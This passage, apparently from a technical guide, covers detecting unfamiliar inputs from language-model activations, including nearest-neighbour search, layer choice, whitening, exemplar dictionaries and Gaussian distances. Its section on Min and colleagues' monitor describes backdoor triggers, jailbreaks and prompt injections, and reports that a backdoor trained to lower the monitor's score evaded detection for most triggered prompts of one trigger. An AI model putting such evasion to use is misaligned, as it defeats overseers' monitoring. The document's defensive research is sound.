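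AP-OOD differs from the other detectors in more than its pooling, so the table alone doesn't show how much averaging harms detection. Hofmann and colleagues tested this separately by changing only β and keeping the rest of AP-OOD fixed. On the summariser's input activations, the detector accepted 59% of unfamiliar texts with β = 0 and 4% with β = 0.25. This is good evidence that plain averaging discarded useful information there, but weaker evidence that the information was in a few odd tokens. When the researchers inspected four generated summaries, they found it hard to attribute the unfamiliarity to any small group of tokens.

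The method also uses some unfamiliar examples, because Hofmann and colleagues chose β and the number of learned vectors by testing candidates on a separate collection of web text. AP-OOD is a fitted distance rather than a nearest-neighbour search. Attention pooling might improve a nearest-neighbour search too, but these experiments don't test that.

A test on Pythia-160M is closer to today's assistants, because this small model shares their general design, which has no separate encoder. The familiar text was the Pile, the collection the model was trained on. The nearest-neighbour detector had an average AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.78 for perplexity and 0.87 for AP-OOD. Its AUROC on posts from the forum 4chan was 0.39, so the posts usually looked more familiar than the model's own training text. AP-OOD had an AUROC of 0.88 on these posts, but at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar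 texts, it also accepted 88% of the posts.

### Which layer

Min and colleagues' monitor scores every layer, so it doesn't need to choose one. It starts from what each layer adds to the residual stream at the last prompt token, which is the difference h(ℓ + 1) − h(ℓ). The rest of the calculation has four steps.

1. Run 200 ordinary prompts through the model, and record the mean and standard deviation of every entry of every difference.
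2. For a new prompt, subtract the mean from each entry and divide by the standard deviation. The length of the resulting vector is that layer's score.
3. Put the layer scores on a common scale and combine them with a Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of layers whose scores tend to rise together.
4. Raise an alarm if the combined score is above a threshold meant to flag 10% of ordinary prompts.

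This method computes a fitted distance, using the 200 prompts only to estimate means and spreads. Its results are still relevant to nearest-neighbour detectors, because both methods require choosing which layers to use for scoring.

Most of the tests concern backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains a model to show when a prompt contains a trigger. Min and colleagues combined seven kinds of trigger with two behaviours, giving 14 cases for each of four models. They measured how well each layer's score alone separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it.

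| Model | Mean AUROC, early third | Middle third | Late third | Cases with the best layer early / middle / late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 3 / 7 / 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0 / 5 / 9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0 / 3 / 11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0 / 4 / 10 |

Late layers did best on average in all four models, but the best single layer was usually in the middle for Llama-3 and near the end for Gemma-2. In Llama-3, the best layer ranged from layer 3 to layer 29, depending on the trigger and the behaviour.

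Combining layers protects against a badly chosen layer, but it can dilute a signal that only a few layers carry. On Qwen2.5-7B, a single fixed layer, the third from last, missed 14.2% of triggered prompts on average, while the combined score missed 0.9%. In one case the fixed layer missed 70% and the combined score missed none. On Gemma-2, where the signal is concentrated near the last layers, the fixed layer did slightly better, missing 0.1% against 0.7%. On Llama-3 the averages were almost equal, but the results for individual backdoors differed widely. The fixed layer missed 0.5% for one backdoor and 41.5% for another, while the combined score missed 30% and 5.5%, respectively.

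The best depth also varied with the kind of attack. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and those with gibberish suffixes or explicit instructions to ignore all rules caused the largest deviations in layers 0 to 5. Prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or document that the model has to process, stood out mostly in layers 9 to 25. Min and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that an operator who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect has no good reason to rely on one layer.

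The combined score also flagged between 12.5% and 15.7% of ordinary prompts in the backdoor tests, instead of the intended 10%. A general set of 200 instructions didn't work as a reference for email or code, so each use needed its own reference set. When an attacker trained the backdoor specifically to lower the score, 76.5% of triggered prompts escaped detection for one of three triggers, but no more than 16.5% did for the other two.

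Chen and colleagues found a different pattern with another fitted distance, which measures how far a response lies from the nearest of several cluster centres in the features of a sparse autoencoder. On Gemma 4 26B, the AUROC for adversarial attacks was 0.96 at layer 12 but 0.83 at layer 25, the layer they had chosen for their main results. On Llama-3-8B, it was 0.96 at layer 25 but only 0.80 at layer 24. Tuning probably explains part of this sharp jump. They had picked the number of clusters and features using the AUROC at the main layer and kept those settings at every other layer, which favours the main layer. The good result for early layers on Gemma 4 is more convincing because those layers did well even though the settings were tuned for a different one.

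Choosing a layer is straightforward if an operator has examples of what the detector should catch. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares all 32 layers on labelled training data and takes the earliest one with the highest AUROC. But operators use detectors for unfamiliar inputs largely because they lack such examples. Different depths work for jailbreaks and backdoors, which suggests that comparing layers on the wrong examples could lead an operator to choose the wrong layer.

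A compromise is to average over a range of layers chosen in advance. *SALLIE* does this with its neighbour scores over a band that might run from a quarter to three quarters of the way through the model. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) studied such combinations in image models, but used the confidence of a classification at each layer instead of a distance. A single middle layer rarely did better than the last one. Averaging three to six well-chosen layers helped some models considerably, especially versions of CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. In some of the larger models, adding more layers raised the error rate again.

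One study chose which layers to combine without using any unfamiliar pictures. It scored familiar pictures with each candidate combination and kept the one whose scores were most tightly bunched. On one version of CLIP, this lowered the average share of unfamiliar pictures accepted as familiar from 42% to 31%, although the share rose from 37% to 46% on one of the four test collections. Tight bunching among familiar inputs is only an indirect sign that unfamiliar ones will fall outside the bunch, and the method may not carry over to distances in language models.

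### Centring, unit length and whitening

After choosing a token and a layer, the operator may still need to rescale the activation's entries. Chen and colleagues found that the typical size of an entry differed by a factor of up to 34 between six language models, so a raw distance threshold set for one model does not carry over to another. Scale can also make distances misleading within a single model. An activation might have a large norm because the prompt is long, or contain a large component that every input shares, or have a few entries that vary far more than the rest. Researchers call a set of vectors anisotropic if it spreads unevenly across directions in this way.

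Three adjustments deal with these problems. Dividing each vector by its length, as Sun and colleagues did, leaves only its direction. Centring subtracts the reference set's average from every vector. Whitening centres the vectors, then finds the directions along which the reference set varies and divides by the spread in each, so that every direction has a spread of 1.

The made-up activations below show which problem each adjustment fixes. Requests A and B are about the same subject and C is about a different one, so a useful distance should put A closer to B than to C.

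| Activations | Adjustment | A to B | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0), B = (3, 0), C = (0, 1) | none | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| the same | unit length | 0.00 | 1.41 |
| A = (1, 0, 10), B = (3, 0, 10), C = (0, 1, 10) | unit length | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| the same | centring, then unit length | 0.00 | 1.41 |
| A = (5, 1), B = (−5, 1), C = (5, −1) | unit length | 1.96 | 0.39 |
| the same | whitening, then unit length | 1.41 | 1.41 |

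In the first pair of rows, B expresses the same subject as A more strongly. Scaling both to unit length removes this difference. In the next pair, every activation also has a shared entry of 10, which makes up most of its length, so dividing by length does little to even out the part that distinguishes the inputs. If the average of the reference set is (0, 0, 10), centring removes the shared entry, and scaling to unit length then removes the difference in strength again. Centring alone doesn't change raw distances, because it subtracts the same vector from every activation.

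In the last pair of rows, the large entry varies from input to input but is unrelated to the subject. Centring can't remove it, because its average is already zero. If the spreads are 5 and 1, whitening turns the vectors into (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and both distances become 1.41. The irrelevant entry no longer dominates, but it still counts as much as the relevant one, because whitening equalises the directions regardless of their relevance.

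Whitening also needs a lot of data. For activations with 4,096 entries, the table of variances and covariances contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers. With only 200 reference vectors, at least 3,897 directions have no measured spread, so whitening would require dividing by zero. Min and colleagues can use 200 prompts because they divide each entry by its own standard deviation and ignore the correlations between entries. This needs only 4,096 standard deviations per layer, but it doesn't correct for dominant directions that mix many entries.

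### Distances in thousands of dimensions

A more basic objection to nearest-neighbour distance is that activations have many dimensions, typically 4,096 in an 8-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues note that anomaly detectors that learn only from ordinary data have often performed poorly in high dimensions. Random points in so many dimensions tend to be about equally far apart, an effect known as distance concentration.

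For two vectors of length 1, the distance is √(2 − 2c), where c is the cosine of the angle between them. If the directions are random and there are d dimensions, c averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. The distance is therefore about √2, or 1.414, with a spread of roughly

1/√(2d).

With d = 4,096, the spread is 0.011. Even the nearest of 100,000 random stored vectors is usually about 1.37 away, only 3% closer than a typical one, so being the nearest would mean very little.

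With d = 20, the typical distance is almost the same but the spread is 0.16. The nearest of 100,000 stored vectors is usually about 0.63 away, less than half the typical distance. So the objection depends on how many directions the activations vary in, not on how many entries they have. If all the variation lies in 20 of the 4,096 directions, the other 4,076 add nothing to any distance, and the calculation for 20 dimensions applies exactly.

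Chen and colleagues define the effective dimension as the smallest number of directions that together account for 90% of the data's variance. If one direction accounts for 60% of the variance, another for 25%, a third for 10% and all the rest for 5%, the effective dimension is 3. In clusters of sparse-autoencoder features from five language models, they measured typical values of roughly 18 to 40. This fits their argument that any one input activates few features and that similar inputs activate largely the same ones.

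The remaining 10% of the variance increases the nearest-neighbour distance only modestly. Suppose that 90% of each vector's squared length is spread over 20 directions and the other 10% over the remaining 4,076. Those 4,076 directions add an almost constant 0.2 to every squared distance. The nearest of 100,000 stored vectors is then about 0.75 away instead of 0.63, still far below the typical distance of 1.41.

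Distance concentration also isn't always harmful. Suppose familiar activations in 4,096 dimensions have length 1 and are random except for a component of 0.5 along one shared direction, which unfamiliar activations lack. Two familiar vectors are then about 1.22 apart, while an unfamiliar vector is about 1.41 from any familiar one. This difference of 0.19 is 17 times the spread in distances, 0.011, so a distance threshold would separate the two groups almost perfectly. High dimensions are a problem when most of the variation is irrelevant and the useful difference is small.

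That can happen even when the effective dimension is low. In Min and colleagues' monitor, the most informative anomalies were in entries that varied little among ordinary prompts. In the example with 20 main directions, if an unfamiliar input differs only by having twice the usual squared length in the small directions, its nearest-neighbour distance rises from about 0.75 to 0.81. Ordinary variation could easily hide that increase.

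Whitening would make this input stand out, but it would also make the distances concentrate again. Once all 4,096 directions have the same spread, the 20 main ones account for only 0.5% of a typical squared distance, and the effective dimension rises from 20 to 3,687. The neighbours stay meaningful if the detector keeps only the main directions, as *SALLIE* does in some configurations, but it then can't respond to changes in the directions it has dropped. Whitening only the main directions is a compromise, but it also misses changes in the dropped directions.

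### Hubs

In high dimensions a few stored vectors can become the nearest neighbour of a large share of all inputs. These vectors are called hubs, and they arise because some stored vectors lie closer to the centre of the data than others. The squared distance between a new vector x and a stored vector y is

‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 x·y.

If the data are centred and a new activation x points in a random direction, its dot product with a stored vector y averages zero, so shorter stored vectors are closer to x on average. In many dimensions x·y also stays near zero, so the length of y mostly determines which stored vector is nearest.

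Suppose 100,000 stored vectors have length 1 and one more has length 0.9, all in random directions in 4,096 dimensions. A new vector of length 1 is about 1.35 from the short vector and usually about 1.37 from the nearest of the others, so the short vector is the nearest neighbour of most new inputs. In 20 dimensions, the short vector would still be about 1.35 away on average, but the nearest of the others would be 0.63 away, so the short vector would rarely be the nearest neighbour.

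Hubs weaken a detector because they are about equally close to familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the same few hubs are the k-th neighbour of nearly every input, the score mostly measures distance from the centre of the data. Hubs can also distort methods that count neighbours' labels, as *SALLIE* does, since one wrongly labelled hub would affect many inputs.

Centring the activations and then scaling them to unit length removes the difference in length that created the hub in this example. Scaling alone may not be enough, because if all activations share a large component, the stored vectors most closely aligned with it are close to every activation and become hubs. The 20-dimensional case shows why reducing the number of dimensions also helps.

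An operator can check for hubs without any unfamiliar inputs by counting, for each stored vector, how many other stored vectors have it among their k nearest neighbours. The average count is always k, so if k = 10, a vector with a count of 5,000 is a hub. Finding one is a reason to reconsider the scaling or the layer before trusting the distances.

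## Building and searching the reference set

Once an operator has chosen a layer, a token and a scaling, the rest of the detector is a list of vectors and a way of searching it. The computing resources the detector needs depend mainly on the number of vectors and how often it searches them.

### What to store and what a search costs

Suppose the airline stores one activation for each of a million past requests. With 4,096 numbers per activation and two bytes per number, the reference set takes up 8.2 GB. The simplest search compares a new activation with every stored one. Because the vectors have length 1, each comparison needs only a dot product, which takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. A million comparisons come to about 8 billion operations.

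A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token. An exhaustive search takes about half that many. If the detector searches once for a 200-token prompt, it adds less than 0.3% to the computation needed to process the prompt. If it also searches after every token the model generates, it adds about 50% to the computation needed to generate the response.

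On a graphics processor, the time for a single search depends more on how fast the chip reads memory than on the arithmetic. At 3 terabytes per second, reading 8.2 GB takes a little under 3 milliseconds. Sun and colleagues measured a similar search time on ImageNet, where they searched exhaustively through about a million vectors of 2,048 numbers each. Their detector took 10.5 milliseconds per image, including about 7 milliseconds to run the network. The Mahalanobis detector they compared it with took 28.3 milliseconds.

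For a detector that runs once per prompt, memory is a larger burden than computation. The weights of the 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB at two bytes each, and the reference set adds another 8 GB. Storing activations from all 32 layers would take 262 GB. Storing every token of a million 200-token requests, from one layer, would take 1.6 terabytes, and one exhaustive search would take as much computation as running the model on 100 tokens.

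It also helps to keep a link from each vector to the text that produced it. An operator who receives an alarm can then see which past request was closest. The operator will also need the texts to recompute the vectors when the model changes.

### Approximate search

Exhaustive search becomes impractical when the set is very large or when the detector runs at every token. Approximate methods examine only a small part of the set and sometimes miss a true neighbour.

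Inverted lists sort the stored vectors into groups before any search. With a million vectors, a program might form 1,000 groups of about 1,000 and record the centre of each. It compares a new activation with the 1,000 centres, then with the members of the ten groups whose centres are closest, which takes about 11,000 comparisons instead of a million. The program misses any neighbour in the other 990 groups, and such misses are most likely when the new activation lies near a border between groups.

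A neighbour graph links each stored vector to a few others close to it. The search starts at one vector, repeatedly moves to the linked vector closest to the new activation, and stops when no linked vector is closer than the current one. The hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) graph, a popular kind, adds upper levels that contain only a small share of the vectors, so the search can cross the set in a few long steps before taking short ones. *On the Design of Scalable Outlier Detection Methods* examines HNSW graphs as a replacement for exact search, which is a bottleneck for outlier detection on large datasets with many dimensions.

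Both methods compute correct distances, but to fewer vectors. The k-th smallest distance among some of the stored vectors can't be lower than the k-th smallest among all of them, so a missed neighbour can only raise the score. At a fixed threshold, search errors therefore cause extra false alarms but never make an unfamiliar input look familiar. Systems that also compress the vectors to save memory lose this guarantee, because compression changes the distances.

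In a crowded region, missing one neighbour hardly matters, because another is almost as close. The risk is greater for small familiar groups, which a search can miss entirely. For example, suppose the circle has reference vectors at 0, 10, 20, 90 and 100 degrees, each linked to its two nearest neighbours. The vector at 20 degrees links to those at 0 and 10 but not to the one at 90. If a new Finnish request arrives at 95 degrees and the search starts at 0, it stops at 20 degrees and reports a distance of 1.218 instead of 0.087. Real systems add long-distance links to prevent this. An operator can check whether these links work by comparing approximate and exhaustive scores for each known kind of request.

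Some search errors can improve detection. Kirner, Schubert and Zimek, in *Good and Bad Neighborhood Approximations for Outlier Detection Ensembles*, argue that an approximation is useful if it underestimates density more in sparse regions than in crowded ones, because isolated points then stand out more. They found this tendency in search based on space-filling curves, which places all the points on one line and looks for neighbours along it, but not in locality-sensitive hashing, which groups vectors by short codes, or in NN-Descent, which builds a neighbour graph by checking the neighbours of neighbours. An approximate search method therefore won't necessarily improve detection.

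The operator should set the threshold using the same approximate search that the detector will use. If the threshold is based on exact distances, search errors push the false-alarm rate above its target. Using approximate distances brings the rate back to the target, but it also raises the threshold slightly, so the detector misses a few more unfamiliar inputs.

### Keeping a random sample

Storing fewer vectors saves memory and time, and the easiest way is to keep a random sample. Sun and colleagues kept 1% of the ImageNet images, about ten per class. With contrastive training, FPR95 (the share of unfamiliar images let through) rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%, and AUROC fell from 0.909 to 0.906. The time per image dropped to 7.04 milliseconds, the same as for detectors that use only the classifier's output. With ordinary training, FPR95 was slightly lower with the smaller set (54.3%) than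 with the full set (54.7%).

The density formula helps explain why so little changed. Sun and colleagues reduced k in proportion to the size of the set, n, so k/n stayed the same and the distance to the k-th neighbour stayed the same on average. The smaller k makes that distance only slightly noisier. Its relative error is roughly 1/(d√k), where d is the number of dimensions in which the data vary. For d = 20, the error is 0.2% with k = 1,000 and 1.6% with k = 10.

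If k stays at 1 while the reference set shrinks to a hundredth of its size, distances grow by a factor of about 100^(1/d), which is a 26% increase for d = 20. Inputs may still rank in the same order, but the old threshold will no longer be valid.

ImageNet is a favourable case because its classes are all about the same size, whereas requests to an assistant are rarely so balanced. If 50 of the airline's million requests are about travelling with a wheelchair, a 1% sample has a 61% chance of including none of them, and similar new requests may then look unfamiliar. An operator who knows the groups can sample each one separately, but often nobody has sorted the requests, and rare groups are the most likely to go unnoticed.

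### Cluster centres in place of inputs

Clustering reduces the set by merging similar inputs. The standard method, k-means, replaces the stored vectors with a chosen number of centres, each of which is the average of the vectors closest to it. A new input's score is its distance from the nearest centre. With few centres, an ordinary input may lie between two of them, some distance from both.

Gulati, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression*, deal with this by approximating each input with several centres at once. For a new input q, their method takes the nearest centres c₁, c₂, … and finds the weights θ₁, θ₂, … that minimise

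½ Σᵢ Σⱼ θᵢ θⱼ K(cᵢ, cⱼ) − Σᵢ θᵢ K(cᵢ, q),

where no weight may be negative and K measures the similarity of two vectors. If K is 1 for identical vectors, adding ½ turns the minimum into half the squared error of the approximation. It is 0 when the centres reproduce the input exactly and ½ when the input resembles none of them. A high error is the sign of an unfamiliar input.

Suppose two centres lie at 0 and 20 degrees on the circle, and K(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/0.08). Inputs at 10 and 350 degrees are both 0.174 from their nearest centre, so k-means gives them the same score. The input at 10 degrees has a centre on either side. Its similarity to each is 0.68, the best weights are 0.56 and 0.56, and the error is 0.12. For the input at 350 degrees, the centre at 20 degrees gets a weight of zero, and the error is 0.27. Soft clustering therefore scores an input surrounded by familiar ones as more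 familiar than an equally distant input at the edge.

The method finds the centres by computing the weights for all the stored inputs, moving the centres to reduce the total error, and repeating these two steps. A second version also penalises centres that few inputs use and deletes any that become unused, so the operator can start with many centres and let the method reduce the number.

Gulati and colleagues tested text embeddings, not a language model's own activations. The embeddings came from Sentence-BERT, a small model they usually fine-tuned on the familiar classes first. They used newsgroup posts, bank customers' questions, and requests to a digital assistant from the CLINC150 dataset. The table shows AUROC for the methods that don't use class labels. The last two columns give the seconds each search took for the whole test set, averaged over all runs on that dataset.

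| Familiar inputs | Nearest neighbour | k-means | Soft clustering | Time, nearest neighbour | Time, soft clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the newsgroups | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 1.41 | 0.23 |
| Half of the banking topics | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.927 | 1.68 | 0.44 |
| Assistant requests (CLINC150) | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.982 | 7.01 | 0.60 |
| Half of the newsgroups, no fine-tuning | 0.691 | 0.686 | 0.725 | – | – |

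On the assistant requests, soft clustering stored 2,000 centres instead of 15,000 inputs, or 87% fewer. K-means with the same number of centres searched almost as fast and detected unfamiliar inputs nearly as well, so most of the benefit on fine-tuned embeddings comes from clustering of any kind. Soft clustering helps more without fine-tuning, which is closer to the case of monitoring a general-purpose model.

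The comparison somewhat favours the clustering methods because Gulati and colleagues chose the number of centres using validation data that included the unfamiliar classes, but fixed k at 1 for the nearest-neighbour detector. Still, clustering can need very little storage. With a quarter of the newsgroups as familiar data, the version that deletes centres kept fewer than 100 centres and had an AUROC similar to soft clustering with 2,000.

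No reference set could have prevented some of the mistakes. In one test, the newsgroup for second-hand sales counted as familiar and those for medicine and electronics did not. A post in the medical group offering amplifier boards for $20 had an error of 0.20, while a post in the sales group from someone looking for used beekeeping equipment had an error of 0.44. The amplifier post counts as unfamiliar only because its writer put it in the medical group, and it reads more like a typical advertisement than the beekeeping post does.

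### Exemplar Partitioning

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) builds a dictionary of exemplars, which are stored activations that each stand for all the reference activations within a set distance of them. The main aim is to map what a language model represents, and the warning about unfamiliar inputs is a by-product. Every exemplar is an activation that the model produced, unlike the centres of a clustering method, which are averages.

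The method begins with a sample of activations from the chosen source of text. From these it computes a centre μ, which is the average direction of the sample, scaled by how far the activations extend along it on average. It then transforms every activation a into

φ(a) = (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖,

which is centring followed by scaling to unit length. Distances between the results are cosine distances, 1 − φ(a)·φ(b). For unit vectors, a cosine distance D corresponds to a straight-line distance of √(2D), so both give the same nearest neighbour.

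Next, the operator picks a percentile p, and the method measures the distances between pairs of activations within each batch of the sample. The threshold θ is the p-th percentile of these distances, averaged over the batches. With p = 1, about one pair in a hundred is closer together than θ. A smaller p gives a finer dictionary with more exemplars.

The method then passes through the text once. If a new activation is within θ of an existing exemplar, it joins the nearest one. Otherwise it becomes a new exemplar, which stays fixed. Rumbelow also tried running averages instead of fixed exemplars, but these often drifted towards the overall average and absorbed most of the data.

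Building stops when a batch adds no new exemplar. In Rumbelow's main dictionaries, a batch is 128 passages of 128 tokens, or 16,384 activations. Every activation seen so far is then within θ of an exemplar, because it either joined one or became one. New activations from the same source should nearly all be within θ too. If one in 5,000 lay outside, a batch of 16,384 independent activations would have only a 4% chance of containing none. The actual evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent and building stops at the first batch that happens to add no exemplar.

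Two activations can be within θ of each other and still point in quite different directions. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, the instruction-tuned version of a small Google model, θ is 0.780 for p = 1, which corresponds to an angle of 77 degrees. Two unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart.

Rumbelow built the dictionary with p = 1 at this layer from 3.6 million activations in just over seven minutes on one H100 graphics processor. Its 5,796 exemplars take up 27 MB at two bytes per number, compared with 17 GB for all the activations. Searching them takes about 27 million operations, less than 1% of the operations the model performs on one token, so a detector could easily search them at every token. The coarsest dictionary, with p = 10, has only 176 exemplars. A narrow source of text may need fewer. With p = 8 and the threshold set on general text, Rumbelow needed 89 exemplars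 for chat at layer 20 of the base model and 42 for computer code.

The airline's 50 wheelchair requests would probably disappear from a 1% random sample, but if their activations lie far from the rest, at least one is certain to become an exemplar. Exemplars also preserve any input included by mistake if its activation is isolated enough, whereas a 1% sample drops 99 of every 100 such inputs. The detector then accepts whatever resembles the mistake. Raising k, the usual protection, no longer works because a crowded region may also have only one exemplar. Rumbelow records how many activations each exemplar represents, so an operator could inspect or remove those with very few, though removing them might also remove the wheelchair requests.

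The order of the text also matters. Suppose the threshold on the circle is 15 degrees and the vectors arrive in the order 0, 10, 20, 90, 100. The exemplars are then 0, 20 and 90. If the order is 10, 0, 20, 100, 90, the exemplars are 10 and 100. A new input at 110 degrees is within the threshold of an exemplar in the second dictionary but not in the first, although both dictionaries come from the same five vectors.

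Rumbelow rebuilt dictionaries for layer 12 of the base model with five different orders and matched up their regions, where a region is the set of activations that share an exemplar. A statistic available from a single dictionary partly predicts which regions will reappear:

log₁₀(N c²),

where N is the number of activations in the region and c is the length of the average of their scaled vectors, which is 1 if they all point the same way. Among the fifth of regions with the highest values, the average directions of matched regions had a cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83. Among the lowest fifth, it was 0.59 to 0.62. Large, tight regions are therefore fairly reproducible, but the test doesn't measure how much a new input's distance to its nearest exemplar changes from one order to another.

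### Pile text, Bulgarian and random tokens

In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Rumbelow tested whether the distance to the nearest exemplar reveals unfamiliar text. The dictionaries came from the Pile, a large public collection of mostly English text. The test used 20,000 new activations from each of three sources: the Pile, Bulgarian Wikipedia and random sequences of tokens. Bulgarian is present but under-represented in the Pile. Each activation belongs to a single token, so there is no pooling. The table gives average cosine distances in Gemma-2-2B-it.

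| Layer | p | Exemplars | Threshold θ | Pile | Bulgarian | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 5,796 | 0.780 | 0.662 | 0.679 | 0.736 |
| 20 | 2 | 2,037 | 0.822 | 0.703 | 0.711 | 0.757 |
| 20 | 4 | 686 | 0.861 | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.796 |
| 20 | 8 | 226 | 0.900 | 0.793 | 0.815 | 0.843 |
| 20 | 10 | 176 | 0.912 | 0.799 | 0.826 | 0.840 |
| 4 | 4 | 491 | 0.859 | 0.709 | 0.766 | 0.797 |

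Random tokens have a larger nearest-neighbour distance than Pile text in every row. At layer 20, the gap grows from 0.041 in the coarsest dictionary to 0.074 in the finest, although it barely changes between p = 8 and p = 4. Bulgarian text usually falls between the two, but at layer 20 with p = 4 its distance is slightly smaller than that of Pile text.

The benefit of a finer dictionary doesn't extend to Bulgarian, whose gap from the Pile at layer 20 is 0.027 with p = 10 and only 0.017 with p = 1. The choice of layer makes a bigger difference. With p = 4, Bulgarian is 0.057 farther out than the Pile at layer 4, but there is no gap at layer 20. For random tokens, the gap shrinks from 0.088 to 0.049. Rumbelow suggests that later layers pull varied inputs back towards typical activations. This is plausible, but comparing only two layers doesn't establish a trend, and Min and colleagues found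 that backdoor triggers tended to stand out more in late layers.

All the average distances in the table, including those for random tokens, are below the build threshold θ. An alarm raised only when no exemplar lies within θ would therefore miss an activation at the average distance for random tokens. θ controls how finely the dictionary covers familiar text. Detection needs a separate, lower threshold, set from the distances of held-back familiar inputs.

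How many unfamiliar inputs such a threshold would catch also depends on how widely the distances vary, which the averages don't show. If the distances were normally distributed with the same standard deviation of 0.05 for each source, the gap of 0.074 between random tokens and the Pile would give an AUROC of 0.85 for single tokens, and the Bulgarian gap of 0.017 would give 0.60. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the figures would be 0.64 and 0.53. Rumbelow reports neither the spread nor any detection rates. Averaging the distances over a whole prompt would probably separate the sources better, since much of the variation between tokens would cancel out.

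Random tokens are also easy to detect. Perplexity should be enough, because each token is improbable after the ones before it, but the experiment doesn't include perplexity as a comparison. A more informative test would use requests that someone might really send, such as the meal-voucher request to the flight-booking assistant, and would rebuild the reference set with the texts in several different orders. The experiment is evidence that a few hundred or thousand exemplars preserve some information about unfamiliarity, using very few computing resources.

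Another of Rumbelow's experiments suggests that distance to the nearest region average might be a better warning than distance to the nearest exemplar. On AxBench, a benchmark for finding named concepts in text, similarity to a region's average direction gave a mean AUROC of 0.937 with p = 1, while similarity to its exemplar gave 0.832. This task differs from detecting unfamiliar inputs because Rumbelow used labelled examples to choose the region for each concept. But if the exemplar did worse because a single activation is a noisy representative of its region, using the average might also help detect unfamiliar inputs, with no more computation.

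### Keeping the set up to date

A reference set is specific to one version of one model. Rumbelow built dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and fed both versions the same Pile text in the same order. An unchanged model would have produced an identical dictionary. Rumbelow matched exemplars between the two versions so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall, but half of the pairs at layer 20 still had a cosine similarity below 0.20, and only 5 of the 176 reached 0.7. At layer 12, the median was 0.24, and 15 of 145 pairs reached 0.7. Part of the difference may arise because the method calculates a separate centre for each version.

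Old distances are therefore uninformative after an update of this size. A smaller update might do less damage, but the operator can find out only by running some familiar inputs through the new model and checking their scores. The same check is needed after a change to the chat template or system prompt, since either can shift the activations even if the model stays the same.

Rebuilding the reference set means running the stored texts through the new model. For a million requests of 200 tokens and a model with 8 billion parameters, this takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or four and a half hours on a processor that sustains 200 trillion operations per second. That is practical for an occasional release but inconvenient for daily updates. The threshold also has to be set again. On a mix of harmful and harmless instructions, with p = 12, Rumbelow's threshold θ was 0.838 for the base model and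 0.650 for the instruction-tuned one.

The inputs change as well. If the airline starts selling rail tickets, requests for them will set off alarms until the operator adds some to the reference set. Adding vectors is easy because a nearest-neighbour detector has no fitted model to update, but adding every accepted input automatically is risky. Suppose the threshold on the circle allows a gap of 10 degrees from the nearest reference vector. If someone sends inputs at 30, 40 and 50 degrees, in that order, the detector accepts and stores each one. The input at 55 degrees, which was clearly unfamiliar at the start, is then only 5 degrees from a stored vector. A person should review additions, or the operator should keep an untouched copy of the original set for comparison.

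Logs of past requests are a convenient source of familiar inputs, but they may contain attacks, spam or the output of a broken program, which the detector would treat as familiar. Discarding the most isolated vectors, as Bergman and colleagues did with images, removes scattered bad inputs but not a large cluster of near-identical spam.

Logs also contain private information. Gulati and colleagues replaced names and phone numbers in the newsgroup posts they printed as examples. Deleting the text and keeping only the activations reduces the exposure, but the activations still carry information about the text, and the operator needs the text to rebuild the set for a new model. Exemplars need particular care because Rumbelow's dictionaries keep the prompt behind each one, and unusual messages are more likely than routine ones to become exemplars.

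If a customer asks the airline to erase their data, an operator who stores a plain list of activations can delete that customer's vectors. Removing the data from cluster centres is harder because the customer's requests contributed to the averages. Deleting an exemplar is simple, but it may leave many ordinary requests without a representative nearby. To fill the gap, the operator has to process the text again unless they kept the activations assigned to that exemplar.

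## Gaussian and other fitted distances on the same activations

An operator can avoid storing individual customers' activations by keeping only a description of their overall shape. A new input's score is its distance from that shape. These fitted distances use the same activations as a nearest-neighbour search, usually with less memory and computation, but they can fail badly when familiar activations don't have the shape the method assumes.

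### One Gaussian

Mahalanobis distance describes the reference set by its average and its covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how each pair of entries varies together. For n reference activations z₁, …, zₙ with average μ, the covariance matrix is

C = [(z₁ − μ)(z₁ − μ)ᵀ + … + (zₙ − μ)(zₙ − μ)ᵀ] / n,

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The squared distance of a new activation z is

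d(z)² = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ) = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + …

In the second form, yᵢ is how far z lies from the average along the i-th independent direction of variation, and λᵢ is the variance of the reference set in that direction. A deviation adds more to the distance in directions where familiar inputs hardly vary. If the reference set follows a Gaussian distribution, a larger distance always means a lower density.

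The five vectors on the circle do not form such a cloud. Their angles (0, 10, 20, 90 and 100 degrees) have a mean of 44 degrees and a standard deviation of 42. The input at 15 degrees is 0.69 standard deviations from the mean and the input at 55 degrees is only 0.26, so the Gaussian rates the input at 55 degrees as more typical. It also rates that input as more typical than any of the five reference vectors, although the closest of them is 35 degrees away. The nearest-neighbour distance is 0.087 for the input at 15 degrees and 0.601 for the input at 55 degrees, which ranks the input at 15 degrees as more familiar.

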